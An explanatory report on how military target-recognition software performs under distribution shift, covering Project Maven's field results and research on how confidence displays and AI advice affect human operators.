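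An operator who believed the 90% would expect 2 wrong answers in 20 but get 15. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change lowered accuracy the most. Simpson gave no sample size, and his "maybe" suggests that the 25% is approximate.

He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The researcher and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings calls such algorithms brittle, meaning they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She traces brittleness to training data with too many images of one kind and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Armed forces struggle to avoid this because overhead pictures of a foreign missile are much easier to get than pictures from the side.

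Better data would probably have raised the 25%, but it might not have lowered the program's confidence the next time something unfamiliar appeared, because the overconfidence also comes from how a classifier calculates its confidence.

### Why confidence stays high

A classifier gives each known class a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With only two classes, launcher and lorry, the usual formula is

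confidence in "launcher" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where *s* is the launcher score minus the lorry score. A difference of 2.2 gives 90% confidence, and a difference of 4.4 gives 99%.

The difference *s* measures how far a picture lies on the launcher side of the boundary the network has learned. The formula does not measure how close the picture is to any training example. A combine harvester belongs to neither class, but its percentages must still total 100. If its long body and raised unloading pipe resemble the features that separated launchers from lorries in training, its picture may lie further from the boundary than a real launcher's.

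In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, moving an input far enough from the training data can usually bring the network's confidence as close to 100% as desired. Real scenes are less extreme, and confidence often falls somewhat when a picture is unfamiliar. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in a 2017 paper that this drop is large enough to help detect unfamiliar pictures, but many such pictures still receive high confidence.

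### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that every US combatant command now uses. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that the project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, pushed to send minimally tested systems to real wars because he thought they could improve only there. As a result, soldiers discovered the effects of distribution shift during operations.

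Project Maven's early results varied widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week after trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where a team deployed it at about the same time. The two figures may measure different things, since software can find 80% of the objects in a video and still make more false detections than correct ones.

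The Somalia software also processed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) reports Manson's account that analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. They returned to it after a specialist helped them adjust the display. During a live raid, an algorithm then detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

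Later moves to new places caused larger drops in performance. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and could not tell whether a tank had lost its turret. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

The US team gathered satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Scores then began to rise, which suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliar scenes rather than missing information. But the retraining came after the invasion began, when the team most needed working software.

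### The 60% and 84% figures

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and attributes the figures to Pentagon data. The figures predate the 2026 Iran war by two years, though some accounts present them as results from that war.

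The two summaries omit how many images the tests included, how many contained targets, and whether the analysts had more time than the software. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline, and that some members thought it unfair to compare software with people because software can search far more ground.

Even a less accurate partner can help a team find more. Suppose 60% and 84% are the shares of real targets that the software and the analysts find. If their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will find

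1 − 0.40 × 0.16 = 94%

of the targets. With the software at 30%, the figure is still 89%. If the software finds only targets that the analysts also find, the total stays at 84%. The person in the bushes shows that the software sometimes does add something, although the analysts must then also sort through its false alarms.

More recent official statements are more positive but less specific. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, as saying in May 2024 that its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) finds that the platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives figures for speed and none for accuracy. In The Cipher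 Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the NGA's head also judges Maven's progress over the year by speed, citing an 80% improvement in the time its models take to process images. Faster processing helps against launchers that move within minutes, but it doesn't show that the identifications are correct.

### Detection and identification in a real strike

Detecting an object that people have missed does not establish what it is or who is in it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm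 workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but a picture of the roof could not show whether the vehicle was a threat.

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made US targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. But the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so a rise in civilian deaths after its introduction does not show that the software caused the rise. Changes in where and how often US forces attacked could also explain such a rise.

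### Jamming and lost links in Ukraine

Unlike weather, an opponent adapts to a target recognition program. In Ukraine, both sides have attacked the signals that drones and guided weapons depend on.

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive very weak. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 km away that transmits at the same power can deliver a signal a million times stronger. Hills and directional antennas reduce this advantage. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, had a 70% success rate when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks, as Russian jamming adapted, the rate fell to 6%, so the early results were no longer a reliable guide to the shell's performance.

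A drone that loses satellite navigation can estimate its position from its motion sensors, but the error grows quickly. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the error in position after *t* seconds is

½ × 0.01 × t²

The drift is 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Matching camera images of the ground to stored pictures can correct it, but pictures taken in summer may match poorly when the ground is covered in snow.

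Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its operator, often as the drone descends towards its target and the ground begins to block the signal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming one of several causes.

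Operators can avoid radio jamming by controlling a drone through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it. Manson told The Wire China that planners do not expect this to work in a war over Taiwan, where drones would have to cross much more water. This limitation is a large part of the US military's case for drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

### Following a target and recognising one

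Many Ukrainian drones now carry software for the last part of the flight. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it if the link fails. A simple version searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the target's patch in the previous frame, which it can do without identifying the object. Because its reference picture is only a moment old, an unfamiliar season or landscape affects it much less than it affects a classifier. Smoke can still make the software lose the target, and it may switch to a similar vehicle that passes in front.

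Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), the president of Shield AI says that munitions using his company's software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. His figure deserves more caution because Shield AI sells the software, but both figures suggest that onboard guidance can make up for much of the accuracy lost to jamming.

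Choosing a target automatically has proved harder. Ihor Matviyuk's company, Aero Center, builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front. He told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried in March 2026, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". But he expects it to work in large offensives against targets in the open, and his company is developing more of it. For now, Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

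US experience has been similar. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the US drones she investigated. The Maven team had trained algorithms on many pictures of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms onto many different drones then held the effort back. Some of this failure therefore came from engineering and management rather than the limits of recognition.

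### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage makes a target resemble its surroundings, which lowers d′, the measure of how well the evidence separates targets from other objects. Suppose nets halve the difference in score between launchers and other vehicles, so that d′ falls from 3 to 1.5, and the software keeps its old alarm threshold. It now finds 5 of the 10 launchers instead of 9. The number of false alarms doesn't change, because the other vehicles look the same. Total alarms fall only from about 75 to 71, so the operator has almost no sign that the software is missing half the launchers.

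Decoys do the opposite, making harmless objects resemble targets. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. If an enemy adds 30 decoys that look identical to launchers on camera, the software will flag 28 of them. A second look with the same kind of camera removes most of the ordinary false alarms but still flags 26 of the decoys.

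| Enemy's measures | Launchers flagged at first look (of 10) | False alarms at first look | Share of alarms that are real | Share after a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 66 | 12% | 66% |
| Nets over the launchers | 5.0 | 66 | 7% | 36% |
| 30 decoys | 9.3 | 94 | 9% | 22% |
| Nets and decoys | 5.0 | 94 | 5% | 8% |

These figures assume that random errors in the two looks are unrelated. With nets and decoys together, the second look also reduces the number of launchers still flagged to 2.5. A different kind of sensor would help more, such as an infrared camera, which can show that a wooden copy has no warm engine. The enemy can respond by putting a heater inside the copy.

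An opponent can also target the software itself. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A person can still recognise the bombers, but in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

### Wider training data and retraining

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to train the software on more of the conditions in which it will be used. Maven's scores recovered in Ukraine, which shows that this can work, but the training depends on people who can label the images correctly. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first used volunteers from the armed forces, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The NGA has since offered a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

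When real pictures are scarce, engineers can generate synthetic ones that show a missile from angles no camera has captured. This would be an obvious remedy for the change of angle in the Air Force test. But synthetic pictures contain only the variations their makers thought to include, so they may leave out the mud, damage and improvised armour of a real battlefield.

Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, proposes routine retraining in the field. Soldiers would collect and label new pictures, find which objects the model is most uncertain about, gather more examples of them, and deploy an updated model. Moore measures uncertainty with three networks. One makes the prediction, and the other two estimate how far the truth tends to lie above or below it. The software then widens or narrows the resulting range until it contains a chosen share of the collected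 examples.

The proposal has not had a military test, and the results it cites come from predicting the flow of streams. Streamflow predictions can be too high or too low, but vehicle types such as "launcher" and "tanker" don't lie on a numerical scale, so the method would need changes before it could estimate uncertainty about a vehicle's type. The routine also needs correct labels from the front, and a camouflaged launcher that nobody noticed will never enter the new training set.

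### Calibration and ensembles

Engineers can also correct confidence without changing the classifier's answers. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into percentages. If the launcher score exceeds the lorry score by 2.2, the confidence in "launcher" is 90%. A temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 1.1 and the confidence to 75%, but the answer is still "launcher".

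Engineers choose the temperature using labelled pictures that the network has not trained on. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this method worked well, cutting one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about 1. But the temperature is then fixed, so one chosen using clear-weather pictures does not adjust to fog.

Another method, called an ensemble, is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their answers. If five networks give confidences of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 20% that a vehicle is a launcher, the average is 66%, and the disagreement suggests that the picture is unusual. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on pictures with increasing blur, noise and other damage. Temperature scaling did well on undamaged pictures but became less reliable as the damage increased. Ensembles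 generally performed best, although their accuracy and calibration also declined.

Ensembles fail when all the networks make the same mistake. Five networks trained only on oblique views of missiles may all misidentify a missile viewed from overhead, much as two sensors on one drone share its navigation error. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation, which is a serious drawback on a small drone.

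### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also try to detect when a picture is unlike those it was trained on, instead of correcting the confidence. One way is to compare the network's internal description of the new picture with its descriptions of the training pictures, and to warn the operator when the new one is far from all of them. The confidence formula does not measure this distance.

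It is hard to find a useful measure of how far an input is from the training data. In a study first released in 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how typical a picture was of a collection of animals and vehicles. Some of the models scored photographs of house numbers as more typical than the training pictures. Later methods avoid some of these errors, but they still need a warning threshold, and setting it to reduce missed warnings increases false ones.

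After the first heavy snowfall, a detector trained in the desert may flag every image as unfamiliar. These warnings are correct, but they do not help the crew choose between vehicles. A good decoy, by contrast, may raise no warning because its makers designed it to look like a familiar target.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It guarantees how often the set will contain the correct label, no matter how badly calibrated the classifier is.

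Suppose engineers have 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on, and want the correct label to be in the set at least 90% of the time. They record the confidence the network gave to the correct label in each picture and rank these 99 values from highest to lowest. If the 90th value is 30%, the software lists every label that receives at least 30% for each new picture. If the network gives a vehicle 55% for launcher, 35% for tanker and 10% for lorry, the software reports "launcher or tanker".

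The guarantee holds if a new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set contains its correct label. An operator who sees "launcher or tanker" also knows which labels a second look has to distinguish between.

The guarantee is an average over all vehicles, which is a weakness when targets are rare. In the launcher search, the software could leave "launcher" out of the set for all 10 launchers and still be right about the other 990 vehicles, or 99% of the total. Engineers can calibrate on launchers separately, but then they need at least 9 launcher pictures for a useful 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

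Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because the new picture no longer comes from the same source as the calibration pictures. Suppose the Air Force had calibrated its program on oblique views and arrived at the same 30% cut-off. If the program then gave 90% to its top label on every overhead view, no other label could reach 30%. Each set would contain only that top label, which would be right about 25% of the time instead of the promised 90%.

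In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee in some cases by giving more weight to the calibration pictures that best resemble the new conditions. Their method requires a good estimate of how the inputs have changed. It does not cover changes in what a sign means, and it cannot help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new scene.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different method in 2021, in which the software makes its sets larger after errors and smaller after successes. Over many predictions, this keeps the error rate near the chosen level even when conditions change. But the software has to learn the right answer after each prediction, and a drone crew may never find out what was under a camouflage net.

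### Keeping software within tested conditions

Commanders can also limit where they use a system. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* asks them to consider whether a decision-support system's scope is well defined and understood. The NGA has begun accrediting image recognition models against common criteria for accuracy and reliability, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. For the launcher software, a useful accreditation would list the seasons, viewing angles and sensors covered by the tests, so that a crew could see that it had not been tested in snow.

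Some US planners hope to choose conditions in which mistakes matter less. Bateman and Manson discuss declaring part of the sea a war zone, giving civilian ships time to leave, and then using algorithms that can detect a vessel but may not be able to identify its type. This raises the base rate of enemy targets without improving the software. If 90 of the 100 vessels left in the zone are hostile, software that can only distinguish ships from waves will be right about 90% of the time if it treats every ship as hostile. The other ten vessels could be friendly warships or fishing boats whose crews never heard the warning.

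## Stated confidence and human reliance: experiments from 2014 to 2026

An operator who sees only the label "launcher" cannot tell a near-certain identification from a guess. Many designers therefore have the software show a confidence figure with each answer. The figure helps a team only if it matches how often the software is right and the operator uses it to decide which answers to accept.

### Showing how sure a machine is

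*Confidence metrics improve human-autonomy integration*, a two-page paper by Marathe, Lance and colleagues (2014), argues for confidence displays. If the person and the machine each supply a confidence figure, the team can give more weight to whichever reports higher confidence about a given vehicle, instead of always favouring the same partner. A 2006 simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had already provided some evidence for this in aviation. Pilots using an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft had fewer stalls when the aid kept updating its confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability.

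Also in 2014, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues), published by the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a broader, three-level model of what a machine should show its operator. Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is its prediction of what will happen. A drone might display that it is flying to a barn (level 1), that fresh wheel tracks lead there (level 2), and that it predicts arrival in four minutes and a 60% chance of finding a launcher (level 3).

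*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes several tests of the model. In one, participants defended a base with air, ground and sea drones. In each of 24 scenarios, planning software offered two plans and recommended plan A, but incoming reports supported plan B 37% of the time. As participants saw more levels of the model, they accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones, with no increase in workload or response time.

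Level 3 in that test combined predictions with information about uncertainty, so either could have caused the improvement. A second experiment separated the two. Adding uncertainty information improved decisions, especially by helping people reject plan A when plan B was better. It did not significantly raise their trust ratings, but this matters little if they chose better plans.

The results were less encouraging for a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Explaining the robot's reasoning increased trust, and predictions improved both trust and situation awareness, but uncertainty information added no measurable benefit in either of two experiments. This is possibly because people in the planning task had a choice that the information could change, while someone watching a robot react quickly has less to decide. In a separate series on convoys, short explanations reduced over-reliance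 on the software, but unnecessary detail worsened performance. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to find out where and in what format showing uncertainty helps.

A confidence display also conveys information only from the machine to the person. *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams* (Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues, 2024) proposed interaction uncertainty as a new form of uncertainty that covers communication in both directions. It mapped the causes and effects from existing research in psychology, data analysis and multi-agent systems, so the proposal is a framework rather than an experimental finding. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* found that only 10 of 50 works modelled the machine's uncertainty about the person. Software that displays "90%" usually has no estimate of whether the operator noticed the figure, believed it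 or knows something that contradicts it.

### When the operator and the software disagree

Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry. The software is 90% sure that it is a launcher, and the operator is 70% sure that it is not. If they have independent evidence, the odds multiply:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 27/7, or about 3.9 to 1

The combined probability of a launcher is 79%, so the team should side with the software.

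Now suppose the software is really right only 25% of the time in these conditions, as in the Air Force test of 2021. The calculation becomes

(0.25 / 0.75) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1/7

and the probability of a launcher is 12.5%. The operator was right to doubt the label, and believing the displayed 90% would have reversed a good judgement.

With only two possible answers, software that is right 25% of the time is worse than a coin toss, so its label "launcher" is evidence for a lorry. Software that chooses among many vehicle types can be right 25% of the time and still be informative. In the two-answer case, the team should overrule this operator only if the software is right more than 70% of the time. Overruling the operator on a stated 90% would still be correct if the true figure were 80%, but not if it were 60%.

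The 79% figure also depends on the operator and the software not judging the same blurred picture, and on launchers being as common as lorries. If only 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same two judgements give a probability of about 4% that this vehicle is one.

A useful confidence display must discriminate as well as be calibrated, meaning that it shows higher figures for right answers than for wrong ones. Software that is right 53% of the time and displays "53%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the figure cannot help an operator choose which answers to check.

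### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice because it came from a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the effect in a 2015 paper. Their volunteers could base a forecast on their own judgement or on a statistical model. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person.

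In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since people may begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it after seeing errors. If so, a few early false alarms could cause a drone crew to lose trust in the system.

Real cases of aversion are hard to identify. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Vincennes as an example, writing that the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner but the crew rejected the identification. However, Aegis could not recognise aircraft types, and nothing in the official investigation suggests that the crew overlooked its altitude data because it came from a machine.

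### The aircraft-identification experiments

The largest experiments on military advice from AI used a simple recognition task. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated it with 236 US Army cadets at West Point.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the image was obscured. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of these rounds. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

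After answering, participants usually received advice and could then change their answer. In rounds without advice, their first answer stood. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. They called these descriptions high and low confidence, although the adviser never gave a percentage. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

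Horowitz and Kahn published the nine-country results in 2024. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the strongest backgrounds. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make operators trust it too much. However, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the questions about AI correctly, so the survey offers little evidence about real experts.

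Kahn and colleagues compared the West Point cadets with the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%, although the full sample of 9,000 did respond to how well tested the adviser was. Neither the cadets nor the matched public treated AI and human advisers significantly differently.

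Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as better calibration. The response was reasonable given the descriptions, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of those descriptions, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The experiment therefore shows that cadets pay attention to a statement about testing. In the field, this would improve their decisions only if the statement were true for the conditions they were in.

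### What the percentages measure

The West Point paper contains several percentages that look alike but measure different things.

| Measure | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after advice, in the summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Answers changed, in the comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
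| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in an easier round | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change after correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows should measure the same thing, because the paper defines a switch only once, as a final answer that differs from the first. Yet one set of rates is about twice the other, and the paper does not explain why. Including the rounds without advice would explain little of the gap, since it would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. In both sets, the cadets switched much less often than the public.

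The paper's rates of automation bias, 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for cadets, cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, where following it could not cause an error. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates, which explains most of the difference from the 18.2% and 8.3% in the next row. Those estimates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

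The last row is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, and it probably overstates aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the analysis included all those rounds, someone who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The measure therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that aversion is much more common than automation bias.

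The two groups also differed in skill. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, so some of the public's "bias" may have been sensible. But the cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

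West Point's training may explain part of the remaining difference, but the experiment cannot show this. The cadets were volunteers from one country who knew more about AI and were mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used an AI chatbot during that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that people's experience of AI advice had changed, although the aircraft task had not.

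The cadets were also students looking at simple drawings, with no lives at stake. The experiment could not test the other form of automation bias, failing to act when a machine gives no warning, because the cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice. A similar test of serving air defence crews, using real sensor displays, would be more informative about combat.

### Wrong cues and majority votes

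Asking several operators is an obvious safeguard against one of them following a wrong cue. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 17 people who searched for targets in virtual reality from a drone's viewpoint. A marker around each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The participants knew that the AI made mistakes and had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves. The researchers later combined the participants' answers into simulated teams of two to eight.

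In dim light, a majority vote of eight people was right 99.0% of the time when the AI's cue was right, but only 42.6% of the time when the cue was wrong. Individuals averaged 43.5% accuracy with wrong cues, so voting did not help in those cases. Voting improves accuracy when most members are right and their mistakes are unrelated. Here the same red or blue marker misled everyone, much as one faulty indicator misled several officers on the Vincennes.

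When the cue was wrong, giving more weight to confident members raised accuracy only slightly, to 54.4%, because people's confidence was poorly calibrated. Even their most confident answers were right only about 58% of the time in these cases.

Across all trials in dim light, the vote of eight people was still more accurate than the AI alone. The vote was right 89.4% of the time, which implies that the AI's cue was right about 83% of the time. The vote did better because it corrected more than four in ten of the AI's errors and rejected almost none of its correct cues. The average individual, at 84.5%, was barely better than the AI.

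The researchers also recorded brain activity and trained a program to predict from it whether each person was looking at a target. Combined, these predictions were 68.3% accurate when the cue was wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that the visual parts of the brain still registered the object correctly when people followed the AI. The result needs testing with more people and in live teams, because the study's millions of simulated team decisions all reused the answers of 17 people who never spoke to each other.

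### Advice that arrives a second later

People may also be better at resisting a wrong cue if they have looked at the object first. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), participants did the same drone task in dim light with two versions of the AI. One gave its cue immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

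When the cue was wrong, individuals answered correctly 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Simulated teams of eight, which gave faster answers more weight, were correct 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. The researchers conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view and notice when the advice conflicts with it.

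The fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy. Earlier research on automation suggests that people check a reliable aid less, which should have made the slow AI's rare errors harder to catch. The delay is therefore a plausible reason for the better result with the slow AI. But some people may have answered before its cue appeared, so the cue could not have misled them.

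The 100% figure is also weak evidence, because with about 150 trials for each version, the slow AI would have been wrong only about 15 times. The number, ages and sexes of the participants are identical to those in the deception study, so the two papers probably describe the same people.

A second's delay for the drone's operator is worthwhile if it prevents even a few wrong strikes. The software could show the picture first, record the operator's judgement and then show its advice. The aircraft-identification experiments used this order, which also let researchers see when advice had changed a participant's mind. This order would be less practical for a missile crew with a minute to assess several tracks.

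### Learning from late results

Operators can correct their trust in a machine if they see how its advice turns out. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) found that this is difficult when the result arrives late and depends on several decisions. They used a naval game in which each of 26 players had five aircraft to attack an enemy carrier and defend their own. Two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence, recommended how many aircraft to launch. Players made one decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each, and received a score at the end.

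Defence timing affected the score more than attack timing. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser tended to send a group as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they inferred it from changes in how the players played. Players may instead have delayed their attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, which was reasonable but did not address the main problem.

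Half of the players also saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The analysis combined both halves, so it does not show whether the scores helped. The scores would have been hard to use anyway, because each was the logarithm of the probability that the adviser's program assigned to choosing that action. A high score did not necessarily mean a high chance of winning, since a badly trained program can give a losing move a high score.

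Combat makes this kind of learning even harder. A drone crew may never find out what was in a vehicle it decided not to strike, so it will learn about some of the software's false alarms and very few of its misses. Even a correct confidence figure cannot replace that feedback, because the crew cannot check whether the figure is still correct.

### Knowing what the AI has seen and done

People and software can also use the same description for different objects. An operator might tell a drone to follow "the long vehicle by the trees" when the drone's camera shows two such vehicles. If the drone picks the wrong one and replies "Following the long vehicle by the trees", the operator can't tell from the reply that it made a mistake.

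Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this problem with a puzzle. A person who could see the finished pattern told an AI which pieces to place, while the AI could see the 24 available pieces but not the pattern. The researchers then showed recorded moves to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, who judged whether each piece was the intended one and whether to accept it. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

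Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchange. The first used the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth added expressions of doubt to that description. In the third, the researchers used the correct answers to attach doubts to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, doubts appeared whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high. The fifth kept the original messages but let participants see the AI's board.

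| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Share of accepted moves that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 36% |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| Description, with doubts placed using the correct answers | 74% | 36% | 53% |
| Description, with doubts based on the AI's own estimate | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 55% |

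The last column follows from the acceptance rates and the share of moves that were right (36%). With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, and people did not reject more right ones. It gave them something to compare with the instruction, without making the AI sound less confident. A drone could do the same by replying "Following the green tanker, 40 metres east of the barn".

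Doubts placed using the correct answers worked about as well as seeing the board, but no real system can place them that way. Doubts based on the AI's own estimate fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% were on wrong moves, hardly better than the 64% expected from random placement. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, these doubts gave no significant improvement over the description alone, and the share of accepted moves that were right was slightly lower.

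The AI in these recordings was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Across a larger set of its moves, 53% were right, but it assigned its choices an average probability of 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average estimate was 55%. These estimates were much better calibrated, but hardly better at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones. On the moves in the human study, they distinguished them no better than chance.

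Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three models became less certain when instructions were vague, but their uncertainty hardly rose when the board contained several similar pieces, even though they made many more mistakes. GPT-4.1 tended to choose one of the similar pieces with nearly its usual confidence. A recognition program can likewise mistake a good decoy for the real object and report high confidence.

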